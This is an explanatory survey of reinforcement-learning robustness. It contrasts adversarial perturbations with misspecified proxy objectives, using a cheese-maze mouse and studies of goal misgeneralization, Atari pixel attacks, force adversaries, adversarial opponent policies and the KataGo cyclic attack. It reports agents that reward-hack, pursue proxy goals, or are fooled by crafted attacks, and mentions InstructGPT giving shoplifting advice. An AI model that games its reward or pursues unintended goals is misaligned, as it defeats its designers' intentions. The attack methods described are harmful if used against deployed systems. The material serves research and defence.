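# Adversarial robustness and robustness to a misspecified proxy objective under distribution shift

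## What are adversarial perturbations, proxy objectives and distribution shift?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. An agent that does well during training can still do badly afterwards. Two properties guard against this, and an agent can have either one without the other. Adversarial robustness means that the agent keeps performing well when someone tampers, within stated limits, with what it observes or with the forces acting on it. Robustness to a misspecified proxy objective means that the agent keeps doing what its designer wants in situations where pursuing an easier, similar-looking objective would lead to different behavior.

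### The cheese maze

We can define these terms using the example of a mouse in a maze. The definitions below follow *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025), which uses this example to illustrate its theory.

A *level* is one layout of the maze, including the positions of the walls and cheese and the mouse's starting position. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which within a level is just the mouse's position. At each step the mouse takes an *action*, moving up, down, left or right. Its *policy* assigns a probability to every action in every state. In practice a neural network computes these probabilities, usually from a picture of the maze. The *reward* is a number that depends on the state, the action and the next state, such as 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.

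The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its twentieth move gets a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, and a faster mouse gets a higher return. Standard training searches for a policy with a high average return over the training levels.

The mazes used in experiments are hardly more complicated. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents on 8×8 mazes, with a new maze for every run, which the agent sees as a 128×128-pixel image. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and a run lasts at most 200 steps. An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step therefore totals 0.1, while one that never reaches it totals −20.

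Now suppose that the cheese is in the same corner in nearly every training level. The designer wants the mouse to reach the cheese wherever it is, and the *true reward* is the reward function that scores exactly this. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy objective* because it agrees with the true reward in almost every training level but differs from it when the cheese is somewhere else. A level with the cheese in the middle of the maze is a *distinguishing level* because going to the corner earns less true return than going to the cheese.

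### Three ways to miss the cheese

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to what an agent observes, or to the forces acting on it, chosen within stated limits to do the most damage. For example, a mouse controlled by a neural network has learned to reach cheese in a particular corner. The cheese is still there, but an attacker alters the image before it reaches the network, and the mouse walks into a wall.

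In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to attack trained policies in this way, on four Atari games. The basic version of the attack changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε. It uses the fast gradient sign method, borrowed from image classification, which computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the policy's top-ranked action less likely, then shifts the pixel by ε in that direction. The perturbation is ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where J is a loss that grows as the network moves away from its original choice. The effects of these small shifts add up because the network's input contains about 28,000 numbers, from four frames of 84×84 pixels. With ε = 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the agents' scores in many cases fell by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has brightness steps of about 0.004, so after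 rounding, the altered image is identical to the original.

A mouse can also miss the cheese without any tampering. The designer might give a reward of 1 for reaching a corner because a corner is easier to detect than cheese. This is a *proxy reward*, a proxy objective that the designer supplies as the training signal. The mouse learns to go to the corner, and when the cheese is elsewhere, it walks past the cheese and still receives the full reward. Scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward is called *reward hacking*, or specification gaming.

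The mouse can also learn to go to the corner when the designer gets the reward right, with 1 for the cheese and nothing for the corner. This happens because going to the corner earned nearly all the available reward in the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained mice like this, moved the cheese, and saw them navigate to the empty corner. The corner is then a *proxy goal*, meaning that the agent behaves as if it were pursuing the corner, although it trained on the true reward. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in a new environment after training on a correct reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure by behavior alone, so the network doesn't have to contain any representation of a goal.

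On a level with the cheese in the middle, the corner-reward mouse and the cheese-reward mouse could behave identically, both running to the corner. In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by scoring the behavior with the reward used in training. The corner-reward mouse scores 1, so the fault lies in the reward. The cheese-reward mouse scores 0, so the reward was fine and the fault lies in what the mouse learned from it. Rewriting the reward fixes the corner-reward mouse but doesn't help the cheese-reward mouse, whose reward was already correct. Moving the cheese around during training can help the cheese-reward mouse, but not the corner-reward mouse, because its reward ignores cheese.

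The test assumes that someone can say what the training reward would have been in a situation that never came up in training. This is easy in the maze, where the reward is a few lines of code that will run on any level. It is harder when the reward comes from people's judgments. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They leave open whether this was goal misgeneralization. It looks like it was if the training mostly covered innocent questions. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and might well have rewarded the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was wrong.

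### Where distribution shift comes from

All three mice did well in training, where the pictures were clean and the cheese was in the corner. Their flaws show up under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. This shift has three sources, which behave differently enough to be worth separating.

The simplest form of distribution shift is a changed environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the change by the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, and in deployment, β. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, as when a mouse trains where one level in a thousand has displaced cheese and is then deployed where nearly all levels do. A changed environment doesn't always reveal a wrong goal. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.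 This is a *capability failure*, in which the agent loses the skill needed to achieve any goal in the new situation.

An adversary is a harsher source of distribution shift, because it picks situations to hurt this particular agent. If one picture in a billion sends the mouse into a wall, an ordinary change of environment will almost never produce that picture, but an attacker who can find it can show it to the mouse every time. The attacker doesn't need access to the pixels, either. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes two-player games between simulated robots in which the attacker is the opponent and can influence the victim only by how it moves. These opponents reliably beat their victims after training for less than 3% as many time steps. They won without playing well, and their movements gave the victim observations that pushed the activity inside its network far from usual.

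The last source of distribution shift is the agent itself. As it gets better at collecting reward, it reaches states that earlier versions never reached and that the designer never examined. Suppose a motion sensor in the corner triggers the mouse's reward. The designer checks the sensor against the behavior of a half-trained mouse and finds nothing wrong. A mouse with ten times the training may discover that rattling the wall sets off the sensor.

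Shah and colleagues built a small simulated world where this happens under a correct reward. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left, and it learns continuously with no separate test phase. At first it chops so poorly that about ten trees are usually standing, and any improvement in chopping earns it more reward. Up to that point, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" call for the same behavior. Then, without any attack or outside change to the environment, the agent becomes good enough to chop down every tree in most of its environments, and it earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns to hold back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

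The source of a shift does not determine the kind of failure it produces. A new environment can break an agent's skills or reveal that it has the wrong goal. An adversary who controls the layout can move the cheese instead of altering pixels, and some training methods use such an adversary.

### Robustness as two quantities

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, argued that measuring a system's robustness with a single number, such as how much a robot's performance drops in a new building, hides the difference between two kinds of failure. The note came out of work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on mesa-optimizers, learned systems that themselves search for actions serving some objective. In a new situation, such a system may break and achieve nothing in particular, or it may go on competently achieving something its designers did not want. Mikulik proposed two axes,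 roughly capability and alignment, and asked how well each holds up under the shift.

Paul Christiano had drawn much the same distinction in 2018, between *benign* failures, where a system does not behave capably in a novel situation, and *malign* ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective. A benign failure can still be harmful, since the term means only that the system is not competently pursuing a wrong goal. The mouse with the doctored picture fails benignly, even if the attacker has steered it off a ledge.

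The two-axis picture implies that more robustness is not always better. Mikulik suggested that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

Mikulik conceded that the axes had no obvious grounding in anything measurable, and readers pressed the point in the comments. One gave the example of a panda image altered to fool a classifier, calling it a pure failure of capability. Another asked why it was not a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. Behavior alone does not separate a system's capability from its objective, since a mouse stuck at a wall succeeds completely if its objective is to stand by that wall. The best answer in the thread was that people usually have more evidence than behavior and can experiment, for instance by retraining the system a little and observing the result.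 Shah and colleagues build this into their definition, counting a model as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch.

There is also evidence that describing agents as having goals helps predict their behavior. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object per maze, or two different ones in successive stages, and then put them in mazes containing two objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict choices between held-out pairs. The predictions picked the more frequently chosen object about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents had fairly consistent preferences that their training objective had not determined.

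In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring something like Mikulik's axes, using language models. They generally sampled at least 30 answers per question and divided the error into bias, which persists across attempts, and variance, which does not. A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal has high bias, while an incoherent one has high variance. In models from 2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned. Bias and variance match Mikulik's axes only loosely, since a mouse that gets stuck against the same wall every time has high bias without pursuing a different goal. But Hägele and colleagues' formula also splits bias into the behavior's departure from the training objective and the training objective's departure from the intended one, which is the same distinction as between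 the cheese-reward mouse and the corner-reward mouse.

### Why skill can make a wrong goal worse

A mouse that always goes straight to the corner can do worse than one that moves at random, because it finds the cheese only if it lies on the way. Shah and colleagues report a more extreme case from a 3D world in which an agent must visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, the agent often had an expert partner and learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that partner too, skillfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

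*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect this. In its model, the designer cares about several features of the world, the proxy reward mentions only some of them, and resources are limited. The optimizer can therefore increase the proxy reward by moving resources from unmentioned features to mentioned ones. If the optimization converges, every unmentioned feature ends up at its minimum, whereas a weak optimizer would have moved very little. Langosco and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learned goals, which is plausible, but the theorem covers only proxy rewards that a designer supplies.

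In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state conditions under which simple or random behavior is safe and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. They point out that a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one given an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to maximize it. They prove that, under the same conditions, limiting capability to the right level both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. How far these results apply to a given machine depends on whether its incompetence is harmless, which is easier to assume for a robot on a laboratory floor than for a car at speed.

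## Why does one kind of robustness not imply the other?

Both kinds of robustness concern a worst case, and in symbols they look almost alike. Let J stand for the expected return, π for a policy, δ for an adversarial perturbation and R for a reward function. An adversarially robust policy solves what we can call the perturbation problem:

max_π min_δ J(π, δ, R), where R is the true reward and δ ranges over every perturbation within the stated limits.

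A policy that is robust to a misspecified proxy objective solves the reward problem:

max_π min_R J(π, R), where the inputs stay intact and R ranges over the rewards that the designer might have meant.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, pose the reward problem as a minimum over a set of rewards that all correlate with the proxy reward to a given degree. Research on robust reinforcement learning often combines uncertainty about the reward with uncertainty about the dynamics, which are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version, which takes the minimum over the reward and the dynamics together. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent's capabilities from its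 goal in the same way, with capabilities roughly corresponding to understanding the dynamics and the goal to the reward.

### What separates the two problems

In the perturbation problem, one known reward scores every outcome, so if a doctored picture sends the mouse into a wall, the mouse has lost true return. In the reward problem, the intended reward is unknown. A run to the empty corner scores 1 if the designer meant the corner and 0 if the designer meant the cheese. A mouse that solved the reward problem for those two candidates would visit both places, which would take slightly longer.

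The set of candidate rewards means something slightly different for a mouse that learned the wrong goal under a correct reward. Although its designer knows the true reward, the set contains that reward and any others that can't be distinguished from it on the training levels.

The perturbation problem also has an opponent, a person or program that studies the policy and picks δ to hurt it. In the maze, nobody picks the true reward R. It was there from the start, and the agent finds the gap between R and the proxy reward through its own training. Keeping out every attacker would therefore solve the perturbation problem but not this one. Liu and colleagues show how wide the gap can be. Their correlation ties the true reward to the proxy reward only in situations visited by a reference policy, a known, acceptable policy used as a baseline. Everywhere else the true reward can be arbitrarily bad,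 and an agent that optimizes the proxy hard may well end up there.

Added competence also has different effects in the two cases. If training maximizes the worst-case true return, giving the agent a wider choice of policies can't lower the best available result, because every old policy is still available. The same would hold for an agent that solved the reward problem. But an agent trained on a single proxy reward isn't solving that problem, so extra skill can lower its true return, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

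### A mouse with two signals

A small example shows exactly how the two kinds of robustness differ. The mouse must go right or left, and the correct direction s is +1 for right or −1 for left. The mouse receives a faint signal from the cheese, 0.1s, and a strong signal from the corner, s. It weights the cheese signal by w and the corner signal by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, and goes in the direction given by the sign of the sum. The margin is s times this sum, and it is positive when the mouse goes in the correct direction.

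In training, the cheese is always in the corner, so the margin is 0.1w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.9w. This is positive for every w from 0 to 1, so all the weightings get every training level right and earn the same training return.

Now suppose an attacker can shift each signal by up to 0.2. The attacker does the most damage by pushing both signals against s, which reduces the margin by 0.2w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2, to 0.8 − 0.9w. Adversarial training means training on inputs that an adversary selects to make the current agent do badly. Here it amounts to maximizing 0.8 − 0.9w, which gives w = 0, so the mouse ignores the cheese.

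Then the cheese moves to the side opposite the corner, with no attacker present. The correct direction s still points to the cheese, but the corner signal is now −s, so the margin is 0.1w − (1 − w) = 1.1w − 1.

| Weight on cheese, w | Margin in training | Margin under attack | Margin after the cheese moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (corner only) | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 (cheese only) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

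Neither kind of robustness implies the other. The corner rule withstands every permitted attack but is always wrong once the cheese has moved. The cheese rule is always right after the move, but an attacker can defeat it every time by changing a reading of 0.1 to −0.1. No weighting is robust in both ways, because withstanding the attack requires w below 8/9 and being right after the move requires w above 10/11. A weight of 0.9 lies between these bounds, so it fails in both cases.

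Better training wouldn't remove this conflict. Amplifying the cheese signal tenfold would also amplify the attacker's shift tenfold. With a limit of 0.2, the attacker can set the cheese signal to 0 whichever way the cheese lies, so the corner is the only reliable information the mouse has under attack. If the limit were 0.05 instead, the cheese rule would keep a margin of 0.05 under attack and have both kinds of robustness. Adversarial training would still produce the corner rule, because the worst-case margin would be 0.95 − 0.9w, which is again largest at w = 0.

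The attack is only partly responsible for the preference for the corner. Because the weights add up to 1, the attack reduces every weighting's margin by the same 0.2, so any training method that favors wide margins would pick the corner even without an attack. The attack adds a penalty for relying on the cheese, a rule that makes no mistakes when there is no attack.

If the strengths are swapped, so that the cheese signal is s and the corner signal is 0.1s, the worst-case margin becomes 0.9w − 0.1, and adversarial training puts all the weight on the cheese. After the cheese moves, the margin is 1.1w − 0.1, so the mouse goes the right way. The training method, the attacker's limit and the true reward are the same as before. Adversarial training selected the true goal this time because the cheese happened to have the stronger signal.

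### How far the example generalizes

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that spurious features only partly explain why adversarial attacks work. Spurious features are signals that go along with the right answer in training without determining it, and a common account is that attacks succeed by manipulating them. If that were the full explanation, fixing one weakness would tend to fix the other, but the example runs against this. The paper's theory explains when a model will rely on the corner.

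The analysis uses a linear predictor that sees some core features, which determine the answer, and some spurious features that correlate with them. The worst attack increases the absolute prediction error by exactly ε times the size of the predictor's weights, where ε is the attacker's budget. Adversarial training therefore sacrifices some accuracy to make the weights smaller. How to measure their size depends on the attacker's limits. If the limit applies to each feature separately, as in the mouse example, size is the sum of the absolute weights. Spreading the weight over more features does not reduce this sum, and using the spurious features helps only if they have a larger scale than the core ones, because a small weight on them then has a large effect on the prediction.

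If the attacker instead has one total budget to divide among the features, spreading the weight does help. Suppose the mouse has two equally strong signals, both s, and the attacker's shifts can add up to at most 0.2. The best attack puts the whole budget on the signal with the larger weight, which leaves a margin of 1 − 0.2·max(w, 1 − w). This margin is largest at w = 1/2. The corner then gets half the weight although it is no stronger a signal than the cheese, and once the cheese moves, the two signals cancel and the mouse has no basis for choosing where to go. Moayeri and colleagues prove their result for linear models, and they also found that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on image backgrounds.

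The mouse example also assumes that the corner was right in every training level. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, relax this assumption by letting the spurious feature agree with the answer in only part of the training data. They also let the features differ in separability, which is how far apart the two classes lie on a feature relative to its noise. To keep the mathematics manageable, they train one classifier on clean data, perturb the data against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

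When the spurious feature agreed with the answer in 95% of cases, perturbations bounded separately for each feature pushed the new classifier toward whichever feature was easier to separate, much as swapping the signal strengths did for the mouse. When the correlation was moderate, the perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature across a broad range of separabilities. Wang and colleagues got matching results from ordinary adversarial training, but on synthetic data drawn from the distributions their theory assumes. Their work suggests that a fair number of counterexamples in training can reverse the effect of the perturbations.

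### Does maximum-entropy training provide both?

One theorem seems to provide both kinds of robustness. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved that a widely used training method guarantees a minimum return even when an adversary alters both the dynamics and the reward. They say robustness to reward changes may help when a designer has misspecified the reward, which is the problem that adversarial robustness is supposed to leave unsolved.

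Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step it adds α·H to the reward, where α sets the strength of the bonus and H is the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and its maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions, reached when each action is equally likely.

Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a target. Ordinary training produced a single route, while maximum-entropy training produced many, some of which still worked after they put a barrier in the way. In a second experiment, the robot had to fit a peg into a hole, and they searched for the displacement of the hole that most reduced each policy's performance. At displacements of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, the ordinary policy failed but the maximum-entropy policy still worked. Both failed at larger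 displacements.

#### Which changes to the dynamics the theorem covers

The theorem covers adversaries that change the probabilities of the next state within a budget. Making a likely transition rare uses a lot of the budget, and making it impossible would take an infinite amount. The budget is at least the policy's average entropy times the number of steps, so a more random policy has a broader guarantee. But Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that the entropy bonus can make training fail on control tasks that need precise, predictable actions.

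The theorem also requires the reward to be positive, and training has to use a pessimistic version of it, built from its logarithm and a term for how unpredictable the dynamics are. The theorem assumes that the agent always observes the true state, so it doesn't cover the doctored picture. It also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case return. Ashlag and colleagues proved that no entropy bonus can match the worst case over dynamics exactly. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, no change in the dynamics can affect the return, but the bonus is still there.

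So this half of the result is a form of adversarial robustness, though a limited one. Any link to proxy objectives would have to come from the reward half.

#### Which changes to the reward it covers

For rewards, the maximum-entropy objective exactly equals the worst-case return over a particular set of altered rewards. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) establishes a similar equivalence for a wider family of bonuses and penalties. Eysenbach and Levine describe their set as the rewards that are not too much lower than the training reward. Oddly, their formula seemed to imply that a stronger entropy bonus makes the set smaller.

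*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) traced this to a missing constant. With the constant included, a stronger bonus enlarges the set, as one would expect. An altered reward r′ belongs to the set exactly when, in every state, the average of exp(β(r − r′)) over the available actions is at most 1, where r is the training reward and 1/β is the strength of the bonus.

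A mouse at a junction gets a training reward of 1 for turning toward the corner and 0 for turning the other way. With β = 1, maximum-entropy training makes it turn toward the corner 73% of the time, and its guaranteed return is 0.62. If the true rewards are instead 0.5 for the corner and 1.05 for the other way, the average of exp(training reward − true reward) over the two actions is just under 1, so the guarantee applies, and the mouse earns 0.65. It could have earned 1.05 by always turning the other way, so the guarantee sets a minimum return but doesn't ensure behavior close to the best for the new reward.

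Now suppose the designer had it backwards, and the true rewards are 0 for the corner and 1 for the other way. The average of e¹ and e⁻¹ is 1.54, which is above the limit of 1, so this reward lies outside the set. The mouse earns 0.27, well below the floor. Changing the strength of the bonus doesn't help, because the average exceeds 1 for every positive β. Cutting one action's reward raises the average more than increasing another's by the same amount lowers it, so the set excludes every change that only redistributes rewards among the actions in a state, and those are exactly the changes that separate a wrong objective from the right one.

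Ashlag and colleagues state the guarantee with an explicit budget. A large enough budget covers any reward, but the guaranteed return falls by the amount of the budget. Covering the reversed reward takes a budget of 0.43, which lowers the guaranteed return from 0.62 to 0.19. If the payoffs are 10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the guaranteed return drops to almost zero, while a mouse that chose by flipping a coin would average 5.

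#### Why a learned wrong goal falls outside it

The mouse that learned to go to the corner under a correct reward is a different case, because nobody has altered its reward. Moving the cheese before a run begins changes the starting state but not the dynamics, and both parts of the theorem assume that runs start as they did in training.

The guarantee still doesn't apply if we describe the maze by the mouse's position alone and treat moving the cheese as moving the reward from the corner to somewhere else. The condition of Brekelmans and colleagues applies to each state separately, and in the cell next to the corner, one action has lost its reward while no other action has gained any.

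Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for any set of reward functions, there is a reward function for which maximum-entropy training yields a policy with the best possible worst-case return over that set. But this reward function is the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities, so writing it down requires already knowing the policy.

An approximation that doesn't need the answer in advance achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case return on ten small problems with five actions and five candidate rewards each, compared with 60% for choosing at random. It does need the list of candidate rewards. If a designer rewarded reaching the corner but wanted the agent to reach the cheese, the method would help only if reaching the cheese was on the list. Listing every conceivable reward wouldn't solve this, because the list would then include both a reward and its negative. A policy that earns 5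 under one earns −5 under the other, so no policy could guarantee more than zero.

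## What does training against perturbations protect a policy from?

Maximum-entropy training produces some robustness as a by-product. Adversarial training is designed to produce it, but the attacks an agent learns to withstand depend on the attacker it trains against. In control tasks, researchers have mostly studied attackers that falsify the agent's observations, push on its body, or play against it.

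### Falsified observations

An observation attacker changes what the policy sees but not the environment. In the basic attack on Atari games, the attacker knows the network's weights. But Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations against one policy and used them on another trained on the same game. These perturbations did less damage but still lowered scores significantly in most games, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms. An attacker can also concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. In Pong, the best perturbation of this kind added a fake ball below the real one.

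Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this kind of attack into a general model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each true state s, the attacker picks a false observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s). In the experiments, B(s) contains every ŝ that differs from s by at most ε in each component. The agent chooses its action by looking at ŝ, but the reward and the next state depend on s. The attacker sees the true state, knows the policy π, and tries to minimize the return. The agent's expected return under the worst attack, Ṽ, therefore satisfies

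Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · E[R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state.

A toy problem from the paper has three states and two actions, and in each state one of the actions earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy earns 100. If the attacker can make any state look like any other, the same policy earns 0, because the attacker always shows it a state where the best action is the wrong one for the true state. A policy that flips a coin earns 50 with or without the attacker, since it ignores what it sees. Zhang and colleagues used this problem to prove that, under attack, there may be no policy that does best from every starting state.

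They also proved that the attacker can reduce the return by at most α·D, where D is the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·max|R|. This bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, α is 19,802, but the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about half a percentage point. In practice, it motivates adding a training penalty on D, or on an upper bound on D that is easier to compute.

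This penalty does not include the reward. It is zero for the coin-flipping policy and for a mouse that runs to the corner whatever it sees. The penalty makes behavior stable, while the ordinary training signal and the training levels determine which behavior that is.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots that learn to move forward. Each cell below gives the average score without an attack, then the score under the most damaging of five attacks.

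| Robot | Ordinary training | Attacked during half of training | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

Robots trained under attack scored close to zero even when they weren't attacked. Training with the penalty worked much better, although the hopper still lost 60% of its score under attack. The penalty also improved the humanoid's score without an attack. Across at least 15 training runs per robot, the penalized agents had the higher median score under attack. A stronger attack could still lower any of these scores, because the five attacks tried may not include the worst case.

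### What a certificate covers

Besides attacking some Atari agents, Zhang and colleagues computed bounds on the network's outputs over every picture in B(s), which can prove that no permitted change alters the chosen action. They allowed each pixel to change by 1/255, or one step of brightness. Across 50 games, they could certify 100% of the agent's actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. If every action in a game of Pong is certified, the permitted attacks cannot change how the game plays out, so the score is certain too. The certified agent scored the maximum of 21 with and without the attack, while an ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible, when attacked.

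This argument fails if even one action is uncertified, because that action may take the agent to a state that nobody checked. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a certified return is infeasible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Without an attack, both routes earn the same return. Limiting how far an attacker can deflect each step helps little on the route past the bomb, where one small deflection is enough. Their method therefore learns a second estimate of future return, which assumes that the attacker will also choose the worst action it can induce at every later step:

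Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ min_{a′} Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ ranges over the actions that a permitted perturbation could cause in s′. Training then favors actions for which this estimate is high. On a simulated walker, the method earned 20% more return under the strongest attack than the previous best method, with about half the training samples. A neural network supplies the estimate, so this is better training and not a proof.

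A certificate on an agent's return thus holds only for a particular perturbation set, set of states and reward. In Pong, these are one brightness step per pixel, the frames that came up in the tested games, and the game's own score. If someone certified the corner-seeking mouse in the same way on its training mazes, moving the cheese would change some pixels by far more than one step and create states that the certificate doesn't cover. If the designer rewarded the corner, the certified return would be the return for reaching the corner. In either case, the mouse can walk past the cheese without violating the certificate.

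A certificate also applies only to the trained network it was computed for. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, trained agents with Zhang and colleagues' method, found perturbations smaller than 1/255 that changed their actions, and concluded that the certified defense could be overcome. In RoadRunner, this result is consistent with the certificates, because more than half of the actions had none. In Freeway, Zhang and colleagues had certified every action, so Korkmaz must have attacked a different network or different frames, unless one of the calculations is wrong.

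### Disturbing forces

An attacker can also leave the observations intact and physically push the agent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an adversary alongside simulated robots. The adversary observes the same state as the robot and applies forces of limited strength at points the researchers chose, such as both feet of the walking robot. Its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two train in turns, each against a fixed version of the other.

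The adversary learned to push the hopper horizontally while it was in the air, to slow it down. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward so that the foot had less grip.

Training against an adversary's forces was meant to prepare robots for physical conditions that their simulator gets wrong. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force opposing the motion. Pinto and colleagues trained robots at standard values of mass and friction, then tested them with both changed. For most combinations, the robots trained with an adversary scored higher than those trained alone. Under normal conditions, adversarial training lowered scores little, if at all. The best walker scored 5,854 with it and 5,418 without, while the best hopper scored 3,590 with it and 3,614 without.

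In theory, this game has an equilibrium at which the robot gets the best return it can guarantee against any permitted sequence of pushes. The alternating procedure only approximates that equilibrium, with no formal guarantee, and can fail to converge. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how the adversary may learn faster than the robot and push so hard that training becomes unstable. The paper instead divides the robot's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the pushes, so a large push helps the adversary only if it does correspondingly large damage.

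Robustness to forces and robustness to false observations are different properties, although researchers call both "robust reinforcement learning". *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing falsified observations with changed dynamics. Neither property improves the robot's objective. The force adversary is trained to reduce whatever reward the designer supplied, so a mouse rewarded for reaching the corner would learn to reach it while something shoves it.

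### Opponents that confuse the agent

In *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker controls the victim's opponent in simulated robot games. It can observe the victim's actions as often as it likes but has no access to the victim's network weights. Because the victim no longer learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning.

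In one game, a simulated humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and an adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too.

Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's success. To test whether the runner's observations were responsible, the researchers blinded it by replacing the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, which shows that the adversary had been exploiting what the runner observed about its position. The same information helped the runner in normal play, since blinding it raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

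The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not win by lying down and knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two other victims lost less often to the adversary than to normal opponents. Attacks were also much less effective against four-legged robots, which observed 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, compared with 24 for the humanoids.

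Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had initially. The new adversary lay where the runner would trip over it, so the extra training may have fixed the original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness. A runner retrained only against the adversary also lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. Mixing in games against the normal blocker mostly prevented this, though that blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

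### Go programs and the cyclic attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that reliably beats KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the training reward is for winning, so it isn't misspecified. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits per move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play, but the adversary could win even when KataGo used 10 million.

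The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a group of stones in a closed loop, then capturing the group. KataGo incorrectly evaluates how vulnerable such a group is. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

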